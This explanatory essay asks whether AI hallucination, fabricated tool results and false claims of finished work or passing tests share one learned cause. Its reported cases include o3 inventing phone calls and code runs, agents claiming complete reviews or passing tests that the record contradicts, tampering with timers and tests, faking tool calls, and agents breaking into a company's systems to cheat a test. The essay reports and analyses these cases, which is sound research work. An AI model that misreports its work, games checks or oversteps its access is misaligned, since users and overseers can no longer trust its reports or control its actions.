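# Whether factual hallucination, fabricated tool results and false claims of passing tests share one cause

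## The three failures and what it would mean for them to share a cause

A large language model is a program that generates text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now give them whole jobs as well as questions, such as repairing a program or reviewing a folder of documents. The models make several kinds of false statement: they get facts wrong, report tool outputs that no tool produced, and claim that a job is finished or that tests pass when this is untrue. Some researchers trace all of these to one learned tendency to appear successful. Others think each failure has its own cause, either in how developers score that kind of task or in information the model lacked. If there is one cause, training a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday might also make its reports on unfinished code more honest. If there are several, developers will have to fix each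 failure separately.

### Three kinds of false claim

A factual hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made when the model could have said it did not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn. Finding the error requires checking the answer against facts outside the conversation.

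The other two failures arise mainly when a model works as an agent, meaning that software connects it to tools and lets it act in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to open a file, query a database or run a command. The software carries out the request and adds the output to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next call, and the loop continues until it writes a final report. The transcript is the record of all the messages, calls and outputs.

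A fabricated tool result is an output, measurement or action that the model attributes to a tool that did not produce it. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' complaints about o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. When one user wanted somewhere to get oatmeal, o3 invented details about a café and claimed to have confirmed them by making several phone calls within eight seconds. Such claims can be checked against the tool record, and OpenAI's list of o3's tools includes a web browser and a Python interpreter but no telephone.

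An agent makes a false completion claim when it reports that work was done or tests passed and its own transcript contradicts the report. Some papers call this overclaiming. In a typical case from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *AgentSWE* found nine unsupported final reports on its agent-creation and agent-optimisation tasks, and all nine asserted completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but if the agents were merely confused about what had happened, they should sometimes have understated what they had done, and none of these reports did.

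*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) distinguishes hallucination from overclaiming by the evidence used to check each. Researchers check a hallucination against the input or knowledge of the world, and an overclaim against the agent's tool records, which are already in its context, the text available to it as it writes. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models sets of files to review and counted which files each agent opened. In 52.8% of the runs where an agent left at least one file unopened, it explicitly claimed a complete review. Ignorance easily explains a wrong birthday, but it is a much less plausible explanation when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened.

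The three failures overlap somewhat. An agent that reports passing tests without having run any has also implicitly invented a test output. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts such cases by comparing the final message with the agent's command log. They belong with the false completion claims because they concern the state of the work. Many false completion claims also come after the agent has done real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them, counting both claims that the evidence refutes and claims that go beyond it. In one case from the same set of sessions, an agent reported "Done" after merging some changes, passing 225 tests and pushing the result to the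 wrong repository.

### How training could produce them

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the text in a very large collection of documents. They don't score it for finishing tasks at this stage. The model learns grammar, facts and style, but has gaps where the documents held too little to learn from. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that a model would make some errors even if the documents contained none.

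Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another model that reads the answer, or a person. The developer's intentions reach the model only through these scores, so an output can score well without doing what the grader was meant to measure. This is called a reward exploit, and training still makes it more likely.

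This could favour each of the failures. Suppose a quiz gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A grader given only a final figure cannot tell whether a tool returned it. A grader that reads a work report may give credit for the words "all tests pass" without looking for the test run.

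The last kind of error has raised a model's scores in at least one documented case. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and the model judging it gave those predictions higher scores even though they were no more accurate.

### The o3 episode

The failures first drew attention together in April 2025, in a single model. On 16 April, OpenAI (2025) published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report for two new reasoning models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and OpenAI had trained these two with large-scale reinforcement learning. One of the card's tests was PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people.

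| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (the earlier model) | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 |

OpenAI had expected the poor result for o4-mini because smaller models have less world knowledge. The o3 result was more surprising, because o3 got more questions right than o1 but also hallucinated about twice as often. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and that the cause needed more research. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 about 8%. On that reading, o3 had largely stopped declining to answer and had not lost knowledge. The pattern was weaker on SimpleQA, a broader set of short factual questions, where the hallucination rate rose only from 0.44 for o1 to 0.51 for o3.

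In the same month, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its tests of a pre-release version of o3. The model repeatedly described running code, although it had no tool for doing so in those tests, and it sometimes claimed to have run the code on its own laptop. A gap in the model's knowledge of the world does not explain this very well, because the claims were about its own actions moments earlier.

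Users reported similar behavior. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who caught o3 inventing clearly false facts three times in about ten hours of use, once in a draft email that credited Wildeford with something he had not done. Another user reported that o3's written reasoning on a hard puzzle included a plan to fabricate an answer. These are anecdotes from people who had reason to post the worst cases. The researcher Nathan Lambert endorsed a theory, already in circulation, that o3's odd hallucinations came from softer checks on its answers during training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found evidence of reward exploits. When it asked o3 to speed up a computation, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by replacing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short run.

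OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it had not. In tests deliberately made impossible to complete, OpenAI classed o3's response as deceptive in 47% of coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, 61% of browsing tasks with broken tools, and 87% of questions about a chart whose image was missing. OpenAI suggested that models may learn some of this from deceptive text in pretraining. It also proposed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

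One model, o3, had all three failures, and its developer had offered an explanation that could account for all of them. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because a training run with several unrelated flaws would also have produced a model with several failures.

### What "one cause" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which people use for at least three different claims.

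The weakest claim is that the failures share a kind of incentive. Graders for quizzes, tool use and long coding jobs may all give more credit to an answer that looks successful than to an admission of ignorance or failure. This claim covers how developers score tasks, but not what the model learns from the scores.

A stronger claim is that the model has acquired one general tendency that produces false facts in one setting and false reports in another. The best-known candidate is apparent-success seeking, which Ryan Greenblatt describes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* as a fairly general tendency to prioritize appearing to have performed well over other aims. If so, training that strengthens the tendency in one kind of task should also strengthen it in the others, an effect researchers call transfer.

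The strongest claim is that the same mechanism inside the model drives all three behaviours. Researchers can look for one with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property such as truth from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe that works on all three failures shows that they have some information in common, but that information may play no part in producing them. Steering is a more demanding test, in which researchers change the activations along a chosen direction and see whether the behaviour changes.

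A shared incentive does not imply the other two. If developers reward a model for confident answers to quizzes, plausible figures after a tool has failed, and positive reports on code, the model might learn a general rule of looking successful. The same rewards might equally teach it three separate habits: giving a specific date whenever someone asks for one, filling an empty field with a typical value, and ending coding jobs with a list of ticks. Each habit would be rewarded on its own tasks, and removing one would leave the others in place.

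*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a related toy experiment, which trained a policy consisting only of a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. Each action was labelled as having or lacking a certain trait, and reward depended on the action's quality. The reward function stayed the same throughout, while two other parameters varied. The trait spread where it correlated positively with reward and declined where the correlation was negative, so the scoring rule alone did not determine whether the trait spread. The experiment involves no language and cannot show what happened in o3, but it suggests that bluffing could become common on quizzes and rare on coding tasks under the same rule.

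The failures could also share a disposition without sharing an incentive. A model might learn to look successful from badly graded coding tasks alone, then carry the tendency over to questions about birthdays, even though those were graded well. A disposition can also rest on more than one mechanism. Greenblatt himself suspects that much of the behaviour comes from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than from a single notion of apparent success.

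A fourth possibility does not involve incentives. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents tools that sometimes failed. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, with no error message. The agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 "across all rows", but the correct total was 48,750. Its arithmetic was correct for the rows it had received. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which an agent takes incomplete or corrupted tool output at face value and builds an answer on it. They count the result as a fabrication, although the agent invented no figures.

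False completion claims can arise in the same way. In one case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker but filtered out everything except a summary line, which gave a count of 236 files and the words "No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the checker can print the same summary when it has found problems.

Missing information explains why such a report is false, but not fully why it is so confident or why the agent didn't look at the full output first. An incentive may have shaped either of those. Different reports can also have different causes. Half the false reports in a sample could come from truncated data and half from a learned habit of claiming success, and we couldn't tell from the overall rate which reports had which cause.

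The possibilities can be told apart by how the failures relate to each other, and the table shows what each possibility predicts if it is the full explanation. "Noticed" means that the model's written reasoning or activations contain a sign that the claim lacks support. The second column is the least useful for telling the possibilities apart, because a generally weaker model might do worse on all three failures whatever their causes.

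| If the whole story is ... | Do the failures go together across models? | Does worsening one worsen the others? | Has the model noticed? | Does reducing one reduce the others? | Do they share internal representations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared kind of incentive | Yes, where a developer's graders share the flaw | No, if training touches only one kind of task | Either way | Only if the grading of all three changes | Not necessarily |
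| One learned disposition | Yes | Yes | Often, but a habit can work without it | Yes, if training weakens the disposition itself | Probably in part |
| One internal mechanism | Yes | Yes, if training strengthens the mechanism | Either way | Yes, if training weakens the mechanism | Yes, and steering moves all three |
| Missing information | Only where the same models check their inputs poorly | No | No | No, unless the remedy is better checking in general | No |

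## The view that one learned drive to appear successful produces all three

Ryan Greenblatt gives the fullest statement of this view in an April 2026 post for Redwood Research. He thinks models are getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at the work itself. He based this mostly on using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on hard projects whose results were difficult to check. His agents often ran for long periods without supervision, and he expects ordinary programming with a person watching to bring out much less of this behaviour.

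### What Greenblatt saw

When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a large and loosely specified job, it regularly did part of the work and reported that it had finished. Its report played down or left out whatever was missing, and often included a long list of completed work, sometimes with tick marks. The model tended to skip the harder parts, where a gap was not obvious. When he asked it to reproduce a published experiment and run further tests, it skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this.

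Another agent ran a script to set up development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told Greenblatt that the job was done. He discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. The agent readily described the failure when he asked about it.

To keep agents from stopping early, Greenblatt required them to write a sentence like "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist" before exiting. The agents sometimes wrote this when it was false. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they cited time limits that did not exist.

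A model could give a false impression without stating anything false. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that he could interrupt it while it ran. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

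Other users have reported similar cases. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays an account from the computer scientist Stuart Russell of a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported all 80 done after opening 11. In a passage that a reader quoted under the Redwood Research post, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described a case closer to a fabricated tool result, in which Claude produced a plot that looked like the output of a calculation it had not done. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band built from three kinds of variation. Claude left out one kind because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother.

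### Why he blames the graders

Greenblatt expects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission. Training may also have rewarded finishing early, for example through a length penalty. He similarly attributes the agents' reluctance to test a whole program to training in which failing tests were associated with low reward, so the models learned to write narrow tests that were likely to pass.

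A notice in the comments on the Redwood Research post recommends it to other readers and states the argument in general terms. Training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their outputs apart. On a hard-to-check task, looking successful and being successful earn the same score, but looking successful takes less work, so training produces models that aim to look successful. This last step assumes that training somehow discourages the extra work. A limit on length would do so, as would the risk that an honest attempt visibly fails.

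Cost could also explain some of the behaviour without any drive to look successful. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon whom Nolan interviewed, says that human raters favoured long answers, which were expensive, so developers pushed models to be concise. If they push too hard, models do less than users asked without saying so. This would explain why an agent opens 11 files and stops, but not why it reports having checked all 80.

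Greenblatt is more certain about the behaviour than about the mechanism. He offers apparent-success seeking "speculatively", calls it "relatively general", and combines it with more specific bad habits and the kludge of motivations already mentioned. He does not think the models have coherent hidden goals or are sabotaging anyone's work, and he admits that a lack of ability may be part of the problem in many of his examples. He also writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the exit sentence is clearly a lie when it is false.

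On conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, Greenblatt finds that models barely try and seem to be "just bullshitting". He suspects that this has causes partly separate from the drive to appear successful. This hedge matters more than the previous one for a theory of all three failures, because confident but empty prose is probably the nearest thing in his post to factual hallucination.

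His forecasts follow from his diagnosis. In April he gave a roughly 70% chance that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks like his, and about 45% that it would be almost gone. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree about what good work looks like.

### The main replies

An employee of an AI company accepted most of Greenblatt's description but attributed the failures to learned heuristics rather than strategy. In the employee's view, models have simple habits that make their work sound better than it is, and they generally admit the problem when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He added that learned behaviours had turned out narrower and more context-dependent than he had expected, and that people at AI companies tell him such problems usually have mundane causes. This is a difficulty for the view that one drive produces all three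 failures. If habits mostly appear in tasks similar to those where they were learned, a habit learned from coding is less likely to affect answers about birthdays.

Another reader made the opposite objection, that Greenblatt had understated the case. This reader wrote that everything Greenblatt described fits models that are trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded. Greenblatt's examples cannot settle this, because a model with many habits that make its work look good would write much the same reports as a model with one strong drive.

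Some readers' experiences suggest that the tendency is broad. The head of a security company finds that when models scan code for weaknesses and find none, they list harmless features as problems, such as a page that loads Google Analytics. A report with findings looks more successful than an empty one, even when there is no failure to hide. But another user noticed that Claude misbehaved mostly on tasks it had begun to treat as impossible, and that simple encouragement helped a good deal. That sounds more like a reaction to particular situations than a constant drive.

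A reader on the Redwood Research site asked how anyone can tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess its work accurately. Models need some ability even to recognise what they cannot do. One of Greenblatt's examples gives a partial answer. Agents built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent presented a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, but it named the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. The agent could clearly have found the problem earlier, although it may have looked for one only because he asked.

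### When a false claim scores better than an admission

A short calculation shows when grading favours a false claim. Suppose the grader accepts a claim with probability *p*. An accepted claim scores 1, a rejected claim loses *c* points, and an admission scores *a*. A claim then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is higher than *a* when

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

*p* is the chance that the grader accepts the claim, which can be much higher than the chance that the claim is true. The model only needs to produce both responses during training, not do this calculation.

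In the birthday quiz described earlier, *c* and *a* are both zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. A fabricated tool result could arise when an agent has to look up a city's average temperature in a database, but the query fails. The grader accepts any figure close to the stored answer, and a plausible guess passes 30% of the time. Reporting the failed query earns 0.1 points. A false completion claim could arise when a grader reads only the final report. This grader accepts a false "all tests pass" 90% of the time, deducts one point when it rejects the claim, and gives half a point for an honest report of unfinished work. All these numbers are invented except the odds of guessing the birthday.

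| Case | *p* | *c* | *a* | Claiming pays if *p* is above | Average score for claiming | Better-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | Claim |
| Birthday, small deduction for errors | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.007 | Admission |
| Temperature | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Claim |
| Temperature, more credit for admission | 0.30 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Admission |
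| Temperature, deduction for errors | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.05 | Admission |
| Test report | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Claim |
| Test report, larger deduction | 0.90 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.60 | Claim |
| Test report, grader reads the transcript | 0.20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.60 | Admission |

Many real benchmarks work much like the first row. An article from the United Nations University lists several that give no credit for uncertainty, including GPQA, which asks science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Benchmarks are not themselves the training, and Kalai and colleagues say that benchmarks do not directly cause hallucinations but do encourage guessing.

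For factual questions, deducting points for errors can be enough to remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring a correct answer 1 and "I don't know" 0, with a larger deduction for errors the more confident the developer wants the model to be before it answers. If an error loses 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Deductions work much less well on the test report, because the grader seldom detects that the report is false. The false claim still scores higher than admission when the deduction rises from 1 point to 3, and the deduction would have to exceed 4 to reverse this. If the grader never detected the false report, no deduction would be large enough. Giving the grader the transcript makes admission score higher without changing the points.

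Giving too much credit for admitting failure can reward a model for not trying. Suppose a real attempt succeeds 60% of the time, incurs a length penalty of 0.1, and ends in an honest admission when it fails. If the credit for an admission, *a*, is more than about 0.83, the model scores better by admitting failure at the start without trying. Developers therefore have a reason to keep *a* fairly low, but a low *a* makes false claims more attractive.

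### Why training might produce one rule

These incentives could still teach three separate habits. The argument for a single rule is that training would reinforce it more often. Suppose the training tasks are split equally among quizzes, tool use and coding. A habit of filling an empty field with a typical value would be rewarded on only a third of the tasks, while a rule of giving whatever answer looks most successful would be rewarded on all of them. The model could also apply that rule to kinds of task that were not in its training.

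The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to make a similar case about reasoning aimed at reward. In the toy model, more varied training makes such reasoning more likely to win out over behaviour that scores well without it. This holds even if the reasoning starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. A commenter on the post said that reward-seeking is the easiest path if it transfers between tasks better than the AI model can learn each task's own skills. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that such motives are plausible because they are simple and apply across all of training. Greenblatt compares the tendency he describes to these motives, but it aims at apparent success on the task instead of reward.

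The argument is weaker than it seems because training on varied tasks favours any behaviour that earns reward on most of them. It favours looking successful only if the flaw in the graders is widespread. Another reader of the toy model pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of some honest habits. For example, a model that checks its own record before reporting would do well on every task with a competent grader.

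Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which cheating spread only to tasks that looked graded.

### Two explanations of false completion claims

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could have produced the reports they measured. One is specification gaming, in which the agent produces what the grader treats as a sign of completion without completing the work. The grader cannot tell this from completed work, and it may even score an honest report of partial work below a false report of complete work. This is the situation in the calculation above. They cite a more direct example from METR's review of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Agents that expected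 the scorer to read their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Controlled experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also show that models can learn to overclaim that their answers are correct while their ordinary scores stay the same or improve.

In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns the wrong goal because the right and wrong goals led to the same behaviour throughout training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Something similar could happen with work reports. If the training tasks are easy enough that a model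 always does the work it reports, "finish the job" and "report the job finished" earn the same reward. Even a perfect grader would not help, because there would be no false reports to penalise. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when a job is so long or tedious that claiming to have finished it is much easier than doing it.

The explanations make different predictions about training. If specification gaming is responsible, the training record should contain false reports that scored well. These should become more common as training goes on, and be rarer on tasks whose grader can read the transcript. If goal misgeneralisation is responsible, the training record should contain almost no false reports, and false claims should start when jobs become longer or more tedious than the ones in training. Giving the grader the transcript would then change nothing. Training the model on jobs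 it cannot finish would help, because the two goals would lead to different behaviour on those jobs.

Smyth and colleagues could not test whether the cause is specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation, because they studied finished models. They found misleading reports in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, which fits either explanation. OpenAI's remedy for o3, which rewarded honest admissions on impossible tasks, does not distinguish between them either. It makes admission more rewarding if the cause is specification gaming, and it supplies the missing examples if the cause is goal misgeneralisation.

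They also describe a simpler way for false claims to survive training. Training often gives a long run a single score at the end. If the score is high, the algorithm makes everything in the run more likely, including a false sentence that did not raise the score. This would not require a drive to appear successful.

### What the view must show about factual hallucination

Almost all of Greenblatt's examples concern what a model says about its own work. A reader of the Redwood Research post suggested that apparent-success seeking is also a major reason hallucinations persist. The reader cited results from AA Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, in which further reinforcement learning seemed to reduce models' willingness to admit ignorance more than it reduced their wrong answers. The view predicts this pattern, but changes in how developers score factual questions could also produce it.

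The argument also has a gap, because Greenblatt blames tasks that are hard to check, and a grader with an answer key can easily check a birthday. That grader catches every wrong date but doesn't penalize it, whereas the grader of the test report penalizes false claims when it catches them, which is rare. The same inequality covers both cases, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

Training with an easily persuaded grader can teach a model to say false things about the world. A commenter on the Redwood Research post built a word game in which each pair of words must appear together in a common phrase. Models learned to win over the grader by insisting that their phrases were very common, even when they weren't. But the models had trained on that same game, so this does not show that a drive learned on coding jobs affects answers to ordinary questions. A commenter on *It’s really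 difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* suspects that models behave very differently in conversation and in agentic work.

The view can cover factual hallucination only if it explains why a model guesses, since ignorance already explains why the guess is wrong. One wrong date looks no more successful than another, so the evidence would have to come from how often models answer at all. The model would need some internal sign of its own uncertainty, and it would have to answer anyway because answering had scored better than admitting ignorance. Even then, the cause might be only the way quizzes were scored. A general drive to appear successful predicts something that quiz scoring alone does not, which is that more training on badly graded coding tasks should make a model decline fewer factual questions, even if its knowledge of the facts has not changed.

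## The view that each failure has its own cause

People who hold the opposing view explain a wrong birthday, an invented database result and a false test report separately, by how models learn each kind of task, without assuming a general drive to look successful. The explanation of factual hallucination is the most developed, and it starts with pretraining, before anyone has rewarded the model for an answer.

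### How pretraining produces false facts

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with recognising one. Their Is-It-Valid problem is to sort a list in which half the statements are valid ones from the training documents and half are random errors. A language model can be used to sort the list by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and invalid otherwise. A model that seldom writes errors must give them low probabilities, so it will also sort well. So if nothing in the documents helps to sort true birthdays from false ones, a model trained on them will write false birthdays.

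The exact result is a lower bound on how often the model makes errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is the number of valid responses to a question and *E* the number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. If the model sorts 10% of the statements incorrectly, its rate of false answers must be at least 19% minus *δ*.

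The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing how often its own output is above the threshold with how often real text is. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because if the two rates differed, the model could predict text better just by scaling its probabilities up or down. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never make an error, but its *δ* would be large. The bound therefore implies that errors are unavoidable for a well-calibrated model fresh from pretraining, but not necessarily after later training.

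Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training documents concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item will be new as roughly the share of items seen exactly once. By that estimate, about 20% of further questions, drawn from the same mix of people, will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Documents about such people give dates, so a calibrated model will also answer with dates, nearly all of them wrong.

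The guarantee is slightly weaker than this. If *s* is the share of training statements about facts seen once and *N* is the number of statements, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

With *s* at 0.20 and 100 million statements, the model's error rate must be at least 18% minus *δ*. With a million statements, this lower bound drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly *s*, so the bound is close to the best possible.

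This extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions or admissions of ignorance. The earlier theory also defined facts oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia did not contain, even if the statement was true.

Invented references don't fit the pattern of facts seen once. Authors publicise their work, so most publications appear in several documents, but models have often made up references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they are right, even factual hallucination has more than one cause.

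### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. But accuracy scores favour guessing, as the birthday quiz did, and Kalai and colleagues think this discourages developers from doing so. Developers use such scores to choose between models, data and training methods, so the scores influence a model even if it never trains on the benchmark.

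The *Nature* version shows the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. In the second condition, the instructions said that only correct answers would get credit and told the model to make its best guess.

| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
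| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made over three times as many errors. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5-mini would lose about 5 points per hundred questions and o4-mini about 56. GPT-5-mini was less accurate only because it declined to guess. When both models guessed, it was slightly more accurate.

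Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 for 90%. Deducting points for errors is an old idea, but telling the model about the deduction is new. When the deduction is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does well on some tests, and one that guesses more does well on others. A model that is told the deduction can follow the same rule on all of them, answering whenever its confidence is above the target.

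Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy for all four, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have rejected the method even though it reduced errors. When the question stated a one-point deduction for errors, the same method raised every model's score. Stating the deduction did not eliminate overconfidence, though. With deductions of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than never answering.

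### Objections to the account of factual hallucination

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that no change in rewards could cure hallucination. They attribute it to the transformer, the network design that most language models use. A transformer always has to produce a next word, and they argue that it has no representation of what it doesn't know, so it fills any gap with text that fits. They report that an external fact-checker, which blocked answers it could not confirm, prevented all false answers in their experiments.

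But a transformer can also produce the words "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this but reply that a model cannot identify when those words are appropriate. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it can, at least partly. When it was free to decline, 43% of the answers it gave were correct. When instructed to guess, it answered about 62% more of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Even if Ackermann and Emanuilov were right, their account would not support a single cause, because a gap in the training data does not explain a false report about a test that the agent never ran.

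*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of reasoning models, lists rewards that favour answering as only one of five hypotheses about why they hallucinate. Others include unchecked claims building up over a long chain of reasoning and a model reusing its own earlier errors. The review recommends training models with randomly assigned reward schemes and measuring hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions.

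The preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to a direct test, though it did not vary the rewards. It put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models saved at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% after pretraining alone and 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models. Missing knowledge alone does not easily explain either result.

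Naboulsi compared questions that had a real but little-known source with questions that had no correct source. A model that invents citations because it cannot recall the real ones should behave much the same on both, whereas a model that responds to rewards might not. His other prediction was that further training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but he found no such pattern, even after adding three more models. His verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The models may have invented citations simply because they had learned to follow instructions and were asked for citations.

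### Local causes of fabricated tool results

An agent whose tool has failed can try again, report the failure or make up a plausible value. It may make up a value because it has had little practice reporting failure. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that benchmarks mostly test whether a model calls tools correctly when a suitable one is available, and seldom test whether it refrains when none is. If training tasks have the same bias, a model sees many requests followed by tool results and very few where the right response is "I have no tool for this", so it could learn that a result always follows a request. This would fit o3's claims to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, but it is an inference that training tasks share the bias found in benchmarks.

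Graders that check only the final answer are another possible cause. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that an invented output and a truthful report of failure get the same score whenever both lead to a wrong answer. But an invented value will sometimes be right, as in the earlier example of the city's temperature, so inventing one scores better on average.

Such graders may also train a model to give tool outputs little weight. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined models that can call tools while reasoning about images. The tools improved accuracy overall, but the gain came from a minority of runs, and in many others the model failed to use what the tool returned. The paper names rewards based only on the final answer as a plausible common factor, but adds that proving this would take training runs that differ only in the reward.

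Other fabrications may occur without any incentive. Kaynar and colleagues attribute many of them to silent ingestion. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the software often ended a run before the tool call could execute.

### Local causes of false completion claims

Developers often use an automatic program that runs tests to decide when to reward a coding agent. If the program runs only tests that the agent can see, the agent can write code that handles only those cases. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes this weakness and a second one, in which the program accepts printed text as evidence of success. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cruder methods that coding models have used after reinforcement learning, such as overwriting the tests, deleting the lines that check the result and ending the program early.

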